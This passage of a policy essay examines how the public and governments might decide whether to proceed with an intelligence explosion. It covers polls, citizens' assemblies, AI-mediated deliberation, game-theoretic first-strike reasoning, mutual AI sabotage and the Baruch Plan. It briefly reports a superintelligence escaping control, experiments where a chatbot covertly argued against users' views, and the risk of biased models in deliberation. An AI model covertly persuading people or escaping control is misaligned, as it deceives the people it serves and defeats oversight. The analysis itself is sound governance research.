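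Some poll findings stay the same when the wording changes. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle option. Polls can reliably show that many Americans are uneasy, but they are much less reliable at showing which policy Americans want.

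It is hard to trace any government's decision to these polls. President Trump rejected global control of AI the same week Politico's results came out, although 44% of his voters wanted to slow AI down. Another 40% thought the United States must not fall behind other countries, even at some extra risk.

Pollsters could make their results more useful by stating a policy's drawbacks. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether countries should work together "even if this reduces" their national sovereignty. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes an 11-country survey that varied the circumstances. Support for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when firms also created new jobs. A poll on a pause could similarly tell a third of respondents that the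 pause would delay new medicines by a year, a third that a rival country might cheat, and a third neither.

Such a poll would cost about $6 million, assuming 1,000 interviews in each of the UN's 193 member states at $30 an interview. Each national result would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. States could repeat the poll every year so that delegates would have recent figures when an alarm went off.

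### A vote of nearly six billion adults

A referendum gives everyone a vote, but nobody has held one worldwide. The biggest national election so far, India's in 2024, took six weeks, and about 640 million people voted. If two-thirds of the world's nearly six billion adults voted, roughly the turnout in India, a global referendum would be about six times as large. It couldn't be held within the one-month pause in MacAskill's plan.

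Countries could instead hold national referendums on a treaty that delegates had already drafted. But the United States, China and India have never held a national referendum. The United States and China, whose decisions matter most, would have to create a procedure that their constitutions don't provide for.

A referendum also reduces the choice to yes or no. In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union without choosing how to leave, and politicians then argued for more than three years about what the vote required. A vote to "keep AI under human control" would cause a similar argument, because supporters of a speed limit, a conditional halt and a permanent ban could all claim the same mandate.

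Some places have found reasonable ways to inform voters. The Swiss government sends every voter a booklet that includes the arguments of the campaigners who forced the vote. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters have questioned both sides of a ballot measure and written a page for the official voters' pamphlet.

Ireland has combined assemblies with referendums. In 2017, 64% of a citizens' assembly favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the next year 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. But in 2024 voters rejected two amendments on family and care, with 68% and 74% voting no, after another assembly had recommended changes in both areas. The government had written its own wording, so voters didn't necessarily reject what the assembly wanted, but the result still shows that a government can't treat an assembly's approval as a substitute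 for a vote.

### The Global Assembly of 2021

For the first worldwide citizens' assembly, which was about climate change, organisers drew 100 points on the globe by lottery, using a NASA database of population density so that densely populated places were more likely to be chosen. They then recruited community organisations near each point to find participants, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. They planned for 60 members to come from Asia and 17 from Africa, half to be women, and 70 to earn $10 a day or less, according to e-mc2.gr's *Global citizens’ assembly to be chosen for UN climate talks*. Few online surveys reach people that poor. Members received a stipend, technical help and translation.

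Scientists and other experts explained the evidence, and the members discussed it in small groups and full sessions for 68 hours over 11 weeks. They wrote a People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth, which reached governments at the Glasgow climate conference, COP26, in November 2021 (*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*). The members kept working until December, after the conference had ended.

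UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised the assembly as a practical way to speed up action, in a message that Global Assembly reprints in its summary. But governments had not promised to respond, and the Glasgow Climate Pact doesn't mention the declaration. The trial showed that farmers and labourers on several continents could deliberate together through interpreters, but it gave them no power over the negotiations.

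### Its successor at COP30

The organisers tried to bring their next assembly closer to the decision. Democracy Without Borders reported that in 2024 they planned a core assembly of 300 people and said the Brazilian government would place it "at the heart of COP30", the 2025 climate conference in Belém. The assembly that eventually met had 105 people from more than 60 countries and discussed food and climate, according to *Global assemblies* by Global Citizens' Assembly.

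The timing was poor again. The lottery for locations took place in September 2025, two months before the conference. The assembly's 22 calls to action reached policymakers and journalists in London in June 2026, seven months after the conference, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*.

*People in the Lead*, the Global Citizens' Assembly's launch announcement, said that Brazil's presidency would invite a permanent assembly to report back at the UN climate talks in Bonn and at COP31 in Antalya. This gives the assembly better and more regular access than its 2021 members had, but an invitation to speak doesn't oblige any government to respond.

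Campaigners want something similar for AI. According to Longterm Wiki, the British group Connected by Data published five designs for global deliberation on AI in 2024, including an independent global assembly and a citizens' review of AI summits. In March 2026 the group began work on a paper proposing a citizens' track for AI governance, with early input to the UN's Global Dialogue, according to its *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

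An AI convention could avoid the delays by recruiting assembly members before any alarm. In 2021 it took over three months to get from the lottery to the first session. A standing assembly that replaced a third of its members every year would remove that wait. Sixty-eight hours is only eight and a half working days, so the assembly could finish within a one-month pause if its members were ready to travel and its briefing was already written. The convention's delegates could also promise to answer each recommendation in writing before they voted.

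### Sharing out the seats

In a 100-seat assembly that mirrored the world's 8.2 billion people, each seat would represent about 82 million. India and China would each have 17 or 18 seats and the United States four. Only 19 countries have at least 82 million people, so most countries would have no seat or would need luck to get one. If organisers chose members at random, the assembly would have about a 43% chance of including nobody from Britain and an even chance of including nobody from Kenya.

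Small assemblies are also imprecise. If the world were evenly divided on a pause, a random group of 100 could easily vote 58 to 42 either way, because its margin of error is about ten percentage points. The organisers of the 2021 assembly hope to have 1,000 members in future, which would reduce the margin to about three points. Each seat would then represent 8.2 million people, and roughly 100 countries could expect at least one seat.

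Giving each country one seat would include every country but treat people very unequally, because someone in Tuvalu would be about 150,000 times as likely to get a seat as someone in India. A mixed assembly could give each of the 193 UN members one seat and divide another 807 seats by population.

| Design | Seats for India and China together | Seats for the 129 least populous countries | Main weakness |
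| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 seats by population | 35% | 9% | Most countries have no member |
| 1,000 seats by population | 35% | 9% | About half of countries still have none |
| One seat per country | 1% | 67% | People in large countries barely count |
| 193 national seats and 807 by population | 28% | 20% | Any particular mixture is arbitrary |
| A separate assembly in each country | Each country reports its own result | Each country reports its own result | A government could control its own assembly |

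Holding a separate assembly in each country would avoid the need to divide seats between countries. In June 2015, a project called World Wide Views held one-day meetings on climate policy for about 10,000 people in 76 countries, using the same briefing and questions everywhere. Discussions would be easier in people's own languages, and a government would find it harder to dismiss a hundred of its own citizens than one. But participants would deliberate only with people from their own country, so Americans, for example, would never have to explain to Bangladeshis why they should be free to risk Bangladeshi lives.

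A sensible approach would be to hold national assemblies that each send a few members to a world assembly. The national assemblies would show how opinion differs between countries, and the world assembly would look for terms that people from different countries could all accept. If the national assemblies and the world assembly reached different conclusions, delegates should see both.

### The Global Dialogues on AI

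The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, has consulted far more people about AI by working online. Through its Global Dialogues, CIP asked people in about 70 countries a new set of questions every other month in 2025. It recruits a sample meant to reflect the world's population, and AI translates and helps run the discussion. CIP then looks for both majority opinions and concerns that only a minority holds.

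The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has published different counts of its participants. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, while its *Democracy and AI* gives six rounds and over 10,000. CIP also describes a 58% result in two ways, as the share who trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives and as the share who agree that AI could make better decisions for them than local representatives. Someone could easily believe one of these without the other. A convention would need audited numbers and the exact wording of every question.

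Participants in the dialogues mostly answered questions about AI in daily life, such as chatbots' effects on jobs, beliefs and children. They weren't asked whether to go ahead with an intelligence explosion. The closest question was whether AI should override established rules or authorities when it calculates a better outcome, and 28% agreed.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It says governments in Asia, Europe and Africa also drew on them in advisory reports and procurement plans. The findings were put to more practical use than those of the 2021 assembly, though CIP doesn't name a law or policy that changed as a result. They were probably easier to use because they were about products that companies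 and governments were already buying or building. A demand to stop training a model would be much harder to accept.

Online consultation also leaves out the roughly 2.2 billion people, about a quarter of humanity, who don't use the internet. CIP has funding from Google's charitable arm, and its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. These ties don't make its findings wrong, but a consultation on whether those companies may proceed would need different funders.

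### AI that helps people agree

A consultation with thousands of participants and dozens of languages would be hard to run without some AI help. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the best-known early test, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. In small groups, people in Britain each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted statements the group might agree on, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system showed the group the statement likely to rank highest overall, members criticised it, and the system revised it.

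More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage was modest, and the experiments covered only one country and mostly familiar political questions. The system didn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. A statement that everyone can sign may also be too vague to use, as the UN's declaration on cloning was.

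Later projects include the Global Dialogues, which used AI to run discussions across dozens of countries. In another, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives worked out what counts as political bias in AI, and over 70% agreed across political groups. A study by CIP and the UK AI Security Institute found that talking to AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet themselves. This last result matters most for a vote, because it suggests that a chatbot could do part of the briefing. But matching an internet search is a low standard for an assembly that can question leading scientists in person.

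### AI that changes people's minds

An AI that can explain a question can also argue one side of it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

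This suggests that a slight slant in the chatbots people use every day may not change many votes. But an assembly's members would spend days discussing a single question with the AI's help, which is closer to the conversation that moved opinion by 21 points. If AI shifted votes by as much, an assembly that would have voted 60 to 40 for a pause would vote 61 to 39 against one. Opinions on AI may be harder or easier to move than opinions on economic policy, but organisers shouldn't assume that the effect is small.

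### Who should supply the AI

The companies with the best models have the most to gain from permission to proceed, so letting one of them supply the assembly's AI would be like letting a party to a lawsuit hire the court's interpreter. A frontier government would have the same conflict of interest. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 37% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union.

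A secretariat answerable to the convention could run the AI on its own computers, using a model whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders could then test an identical copy, and the developer couldn't change the model halfway through. But the developer might have biased the model during training, and it may explain the evidence less well than the best model available.

Using several models would make bias easier to find. Organisers could split the assembly at random, give each half a different model, and compare the votes. With 1,000 members, a gap of more than about six percentage points between the halves would be unlikely to occur by chance. With 100 members, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 20 points, so the test would detect only a very large bias, which is a strong argument for a larger assembly. A third group with only human facilitators would show whether both models shifted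 votes in the same direction.

Organisers could also limit AI to tasks such as translating speeches and finding passages in the briefing, which carry less risk than answering "How should I vote?" Translations can still mislead, so bilingual observers should check samples. Publishing the AI's conversations, without names, would let journalists look for bias that the organisers missed. People for and against a pause could write the briefing together, with separate pages where they disagree, and members could question both sides in person.

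### Asking people whose governments censor them

The polls by Public First and YouGov covered the United States but not China, the other frontier state. Foreign pollsters need official approval to work in China, and respondents may hide their views. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick found that over 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but between 50% and 70% did when asked by a more anonymous method.

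Pollsters could use a list experiment to ask about AI. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government should stop building more powerful AI". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody knows which individuals do. This protects people who are afraid to answer, though it can't help people whom censors have kept from hearing the arguments.

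Assemblies are more exposed to government pressure, because members speak in front of others and a government can find out who they are. Suppose a 100-seat assembly votes 58 to 42 for a pause, and all 17 Chinese members vote with the majority. Without them, the pause would have lost 42 to 41. They may have been convinced, or officials may have told them how to vote. A secret ballot would make it harder to punish members for their votes, but wouldn't stop a government from choosing loyal members.

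Leaving China out would exclude a sixth of humanity, so it seems better to include its people and publish enough detail for others to judge the process. Organisers could report how they recruited members in each country, whether independent observers were present and whether members could read the full briefing. They could then give the result with and without the countries that failed these tests. If the outcome was the same either way, it would be much more convincing than the 58 to 42 in the example.

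### Whether the public can judge

A common objection is that ordinary people know too little about AI to decide whether to go ahead with an intelligence explosion, and polls give it some support. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports a nine-country survey of nearly 14,000 people, in which 41% to 45% of respondents in five European countries were neutral or didn't know what to think about AI. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of American voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, yet only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes another American poll, in which voters of both parties wanted the public to decide AI's future but ranked AI last of 13 issues.

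Attention is lower in some places than in others. In Public First's June survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media (2026).

The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1957 why voters might sensibly stay ignorant. Studying an issue takes time, and one vote almost never changes the result. In a referendum with nearly six billion voters, one vote would be even less likely to change it. A member of a 100-seat assembly has one vote in a hundred, time to study and experts to question, so voter ignorance is a much stronger objection to a referendum than to an assembly.

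The objection also treats the decision as purely technical. Under the framework convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, scientists would estimate the danger and a council of governments would decide how much of it to accept. An assembly could recommend that limit, because AI researchers have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. Asking the public to certify that a model is safe would be a mistake. The Statement on Superintelligence likewise separates its requirement for public buy-in from its requirement for scientific consensus.

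This division of labour is harder to maintain when experts disagree by a factor of ten or more, because assembly members have to decide whom to believe. They can't rerun the tests, and developers may have redacted the most important results. But government ministers would face the same problem. Even without knowing machine learning, members could at least refuse to approve a step until independent evaluators had seen the evidence.

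## How distrust and fear of a first strike affect the talks

The leading country may keep getting stronger while assemblies and delegates are still talking. A rival that expects it to become dominant may attack before that happens, even if both countries would be better off with a deal. This first strike could be a cyberattack on a training run, sabotage of a chip factory or a missile strike on a data centre.

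### Promises that a rival can't rely on

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is almost always some deal that each would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders who know this still go to war. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later be able to break it and can't prove that it won't.

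Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. People often keep promises because they would be punished later for breaking them, but a gunslinger who has been shot in the back can't punish the shooter. Similarly, a country that a rival had overpowered with superintelligence couldn't punish the rival for breaking its promise.

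The problem can arise even if neither side wants to attack. Suppose country A is about to become much stronger than country B. A would promise B generous terms to avoid an attack today, but both know that once A is stronger, it can demand more and B will have to give in. In Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

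In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But nobody could have held a stronger Russia to that promise, so it wasn't worth making. Fearon thinks this fear contributed to the First World War by making German leaders more willing to risk it, but that mistakes also helped to bring it about.

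### When B would strike

Suppose that everything at stake between A and B, including their security, wealth and influence, adds up to 1. A is about to launch an intelligence explosion. If B strikes first, it will hold 0.40 afterwards, but its losses from the strike will be 0.15, leaving it with a net 0.25. If A goes ahead alone, B expects to end up with 0.10, so B strikes.

A could offer B a deal that gives B 0.30 and leaves A with 0.70. Both should prefer this to a strike, which would be worth 0.25 to B and at most 0.60 to A. But once A has superintelligence, it could break the deal and take 0.90, leaving B with 0.10. If B thinks A will keep the deal with probability q, the deal is worth 0.30q + 0.10(1 − q) to B. B therefore holds back only if it thinks A is at least 75% likely to keep its word, because below that the deal is worth less to B than a strike.

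The cost of striking makes a great difference to how much trust B needs.

| Cost of the strike to B | What striking is worth to B | How likely A must be to keep a deal worth 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | B has no reason to strike even without a deal |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | Even certainty isn't enough |

If a cyberattack works as well as a missile and lowers B's payoff by only 0.05, A has to offer B more. B would accept a deal worth 0.45 if it thought A about 71% likely to keep it. But a cyberattack may also achieve less than a missile. If it only delayed A by a few weeks and left B with 0.20 instead of 0.40, it would be worth 0.15 after subtracting the 0.05, and B would accept the original deal if it thought A just 25% likely to keep it.

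### Why the speed of the change matters

Fearon's model shows that a country may attack when it expects its power to fall far enough. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately. A rising country can't credibly promise to accept less than it could later win by force. If the share left for its rival is worth less to the rival than fighting now, no promise will prevent a war.

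For countries that care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition for preventive war is

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising country's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. If fighting would destroy 20%, the declining country attacks when it expects its chance of winning to drop by more than 25 percentage points. If sabotage would destroy only 5%, a drop of just over five points is enough. If war would destroy half the prize or more, no drop is large enough, which is one reason why nuclear weapons discourage preventive war.

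Peace is easier to negotiate when power shifts slowly. Suppose again that fighting would destroy 20% of the prize, and that AI will raise A's chance of winning by 40 points. If the whole gain comes within a year, B attacks. If it is spread over four years, at ten points a year, A can offer B enough each year to prevent a war. Limiting the pace of AI development could therefore make war less likely, as well as give safety researchers more time.

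A first-strike advantage can also make peace unstable. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war that it starts and a 35% chance of winning one that B starts. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting, their combined loss of 20% is smaller than the 25-point advantage of striking first, so under any division at least one side would gain by attacking. Fearon doubts that such advantages have often been this large. Even Europe's leaders in 1914, who thought striking first mattered a great deal, had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer.

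### Whether anyone would really attack

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give good reasons to think that neither the United States nor China would attack the other over AI. They point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not eliminate a rival's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

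The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a country might take the same risk if a rival's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Countries could also misjudge their chances. Governments can count missiles by satellite, but they can't measure AI capability that way, so two rivals could each believe they were ahead.

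How badly B would do if A went ahead depends partly on nuclear deterrence. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or shoot down nearly all its missiles. Fearon doubts this. In his essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts. If he is right, and B believes its weapons would survive, B might expect 0.25 instead of 0.10 and have no reason to strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make itself more resilient to a rival's AI, whichever country gets ahead. If China took the same measures, both countries would be less tempted to strike first.

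Warning leaders about superintelligence may also make an attack more likely. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a framework for when countries might attack over AI. The newsletter Import AI concluded from their work that a race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. A convention would have to persuade governments that an intelligence explosion was important enough to negotiate over, and some would then think it worth fighting over too. Keeping them ignorant would hardly be safer, since they might discover the danger during a crisis, with no agreement in place.

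### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each country would know that its rivals would sabotage any attempt it made to seize a decisive lead in AI, so it wouldn't try.

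MAIM assumes that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a similar arrangement may come about by default. Sabotage could start with cyberattacks and model poisoning, and escalate to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want countries to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see into them, and tell each other in advance how they would escalate.

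Critics doubt that countries would know when to carry out the threat, since an intelligence explosion may have no clear starting point. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the plan assumes. Suppose 10% of a rival's large projects are real attempts at dominance, and spies flag 90% of those but also 20% of the harmless ones. If a country struck every flagged project, two strikes in three would hit a harmless one.

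The threat of sabotage may not be believable either. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises this objection and adds that there is no clear threshold and that intelligence about rivals is weak. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that if sabotage delayed a project by only a few months, a government would have to keep attacking a nuclear-armed country to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that countries would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone planned for it, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence.

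The critics have the better case on whether the threat would reliably stop a launch. But a threat too weak to deter a rival could still lead to war, so the stabilising measures are worth having even if MAIM fails as a strategy. Mutual sabotage would also give countries very unequal influence over the decision, since the United States and China could each in effect veto the other's launch, while Kenya and the island state in the earlier example would have no say.

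Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that openly allows limited military action, such as a narrowly targeted airstrike, against a country that tries to build superintelligence. Force would be a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and it would have to stop once the danger was gone. They think stating this openly makes the threat of force more effective and harder to abuse. Written conditions are safer than secret ones, but a country that hadn't signed might see the treaty as a declaration that others intended to attack it.

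### Whether countries would stop if others did

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that governments are rational and well informed, and argues that both assumptions count against racing. If superintelligence could defeat a superpower's military, China would have good reason to attack an American project. A superintelligence that escaped control would also threaten the country that built it, and even one that obeyed could give a few people enough power to overthrow a democracy.

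They see three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or rivals might believe they could still win, but that requires a close race, which the United States might lose. Rivals may well believe today that they could still win. If so, a long American lead could be more dangerous than a short one, even though it would give the United States more time to be careful.

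The disagreement about racing is partly about what kind of game the countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so trust alone can't stop them. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2026 RAND report, models each country as weighing the advantage of being first against the risks. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing turn the situation into a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

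With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. This threshold is far below the 75% in the strike example because mutual restraint is worth so much more than any other outcome. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50%. The payoffs are only an illustration, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think countries could cooperate even if they couldn't detect every violation.

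Distrust and fear also explain why a country might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the United States regards a Chinese superintelligence as being as disastrous as losing control, it goes ahead. An agreement would only need to bring the 20% below 10% to change that choice, so it could be useful even if it didn't eliminate the risk.

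*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which one country's waiting doesn't make a global catastrophe any less likely. The size of the catastrophe therefore has no effect on when a country deploys its AI. During the Cold War, by contrast, a country that waited could avoid a nuclear war, so the prospect of a more destructive war gave it more reason to wait. If a rival will build the same dangerous AI anyway, one country's restraint achieves little, but an agreement that stops both avoids this problem.

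The model by Roussel and colleagues, in which two states race or pause, puts numbers on when self-interest favours a moratorium. A state that pauses removes the risk of catastrophe from its own AI but becomes less likely to win. If its rival pauses, it is in the state's interest to pause too when

C ≥ W × p × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) / (1 − s) − 1

C is the cost of losing control of AI, compared with a benefit of 1 for winning safely. W is the winner's advantage over the loser, p is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and s is the chance that a state which races avoids catastrophe. σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With a winner-takes-all prize, a 15% risk from racing, evenly matched states and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), C has to be at least 1.6. Either doubling σ or reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the minimum to about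 0.8.

A second formula gives the cost, C, at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. For evenly matched states, C must be almost 9. Applying both formulas to unequal states shows how much a lead matters.

| Front-runner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | If C is 2 | If C is 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Both pause if each trusts the other to | Both pause if each trusts the other to |
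| 73% | Both race | Both pause if each trusts the other to |
| 88% | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races | Both pause |

A laggard can be harder to restrain than a front-runner because it has little to lose by taking risks. Sharing the benefits would help by reducing the winner's advantage. But the two states in this model can only race or pause, not attack, and they choose only once, knowing how far ahead or behind they are. So even where a moratorium would benefit both sides, the model doesn't show that they would reach one peacefully.

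### How talks could prevent a strike or provoke one

If countries announce in advance what will trigger a convention, they all know when the situation is about to change. Suppose a strike is worth 0.25 to B before the trigger but only 0.15 afterwards, because A will then tighten its security. A deal is worth 0.30 to B if A keeps it and 0.10 if A breaks it. B thinks these are equally likely, so it expects 0.20 from the talks. That is better than striking after the trigger but worse than striking before it, so B attacks before the talks can start.

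To avoid this, the trigger must not look like B's last chance to strike. An automatic pause would help, because crossing the threshold would then stop A's progress rather than mark the point where A pulls away. MacAskill's plan also sets the trigger early enough for other countries to keep some credible threats during the talks. B's power to strike gives A a reason to share, even though leaving B with that power sounds dangerous. If B couldn't strike at all, A could go ahead alone and leave B with 0.10.

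Long talks also give the leading country reason to fear that a laggard will secretly keep working and catch up. The leader may then suspect that every request for more time is a trick, even when the laggard's delegates just need to consult their government. MacAskill's rule that rivals must pause before they can attend deals with part of this problem. A fixed end date would deal with more of it, provided both sides know what happens if they don't agree by then.

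Disclosure can calm a rival by showing that a project is harmless, but it can also show the rival what to attack. Before Japan went to war with Russia in 1904, its chief of staff put the chance of victory at 50%, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan might have won concessions by proving its strength. But Fearon notes that revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work, and Russia wouldn't have believed claims without proof.

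AI inspections would involve the same trade-off. Inspectors who checked that a data centre wasn't training a forbidden model could also learn how to disable it, or see what the military was doing there. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the clusters without learning about the military systems. Their argument depends on superintelligence projects remaining large and easy to recognise. If developers could spread training over many small sites, inspectors would have to see much more.

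A promised share of the benefits reduces B's gain from striking only as far as B believes the promise. A can make the promise more believable by handing over part of the share early. If B received 0.20 that A couldn't take back, with another 0.10 promised for later, it would hold back even if it thought the second part only 50% likely to arrive. If it received 0.25 at the start, it wouldn't need to trust A at all. A could, for example, transfer chips to data centres in B's territory, though this would also help B to catch up. Fearon points to a precedent in European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too, so that they would have less reason to attack it.

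*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will get powerful AI first. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how its models behave, use hardware to keep AI from having certain capabilities, and restrict who may use the models and for what. These measures might prevent abuse by American officials, but many would be hard for China to check. Fearon explains that a statement convinces nobody if making it requires no sacrifice, because a country with bad intentions would say the same thing. Rivals would have more reason to believe the United States if it gave up something that a country seeking dominance would keep.

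### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The closest precedent for negotiating about such a technology began less than a year after the atomic bombs fell on Japan. The United States was the only country with the bomb, but the Soviet Union was working hard to build one. On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission.

Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines. Its inspectors could enter any country. The permanent members of the Security Council couldn't use their vetoes to protect violators from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share its knowledge, but only after the system of control was working.

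Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a ban on making and using nuclear weapons, and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. They would separately work out how to enforce it, and the veto would stay.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What comes first | Inspection and control | A ban and the destruction of all bombs |
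| Who takes the early risk | The Soviet Union, by opening its territory while America keeps its bombs | The United States, by giving up its bombs before it can check on others |
| Veto over punishment | None | Kept |

Each plan required the other side to make itself vulnerable first and rely on a promise. The Soviet Union also had reason to distrust an authority in which the United States and its friends would have most of the votes. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

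On 30 December the commission approved a version of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and in 1948 vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have endorsed the commission's work. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Better terms might not have been enough, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build the bomb and probably wouldn't have given it up. But matching steps by both sides, such as destroying some bombs for each region opened to inspectors, would at least have tested whether he would. An AI agreement could use a similar exchange, with the front-runner making some concession for each round of inspections.

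The history of the Baruch Plan also shows the risk of relying on intelligence estimates. Shortly before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the CIA thought 1953 was the most likely date for one. The United States had a reason to attack while it alone had the weapon, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to force the Soviet Union to accept international control. The US government did neither, which suggests that governments can resist the temptation to attack first. But it had only a handful of bombs in 1946, and it thought it had more time than it did. A government that watched a rival's AI improve month by month might feel much more pressure to attack.

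### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China began discussing some of these dangers in 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes talks held in September as their first AI dialogue, although officials from both countries had met about AI in Geneva in 2024. President Xi then visited the White House on 24 September. The United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

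China's official account of the visit said the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily covered a discussion of practical next steps at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). The coverage is modest evidence that Beijing wanted the talks to continue.

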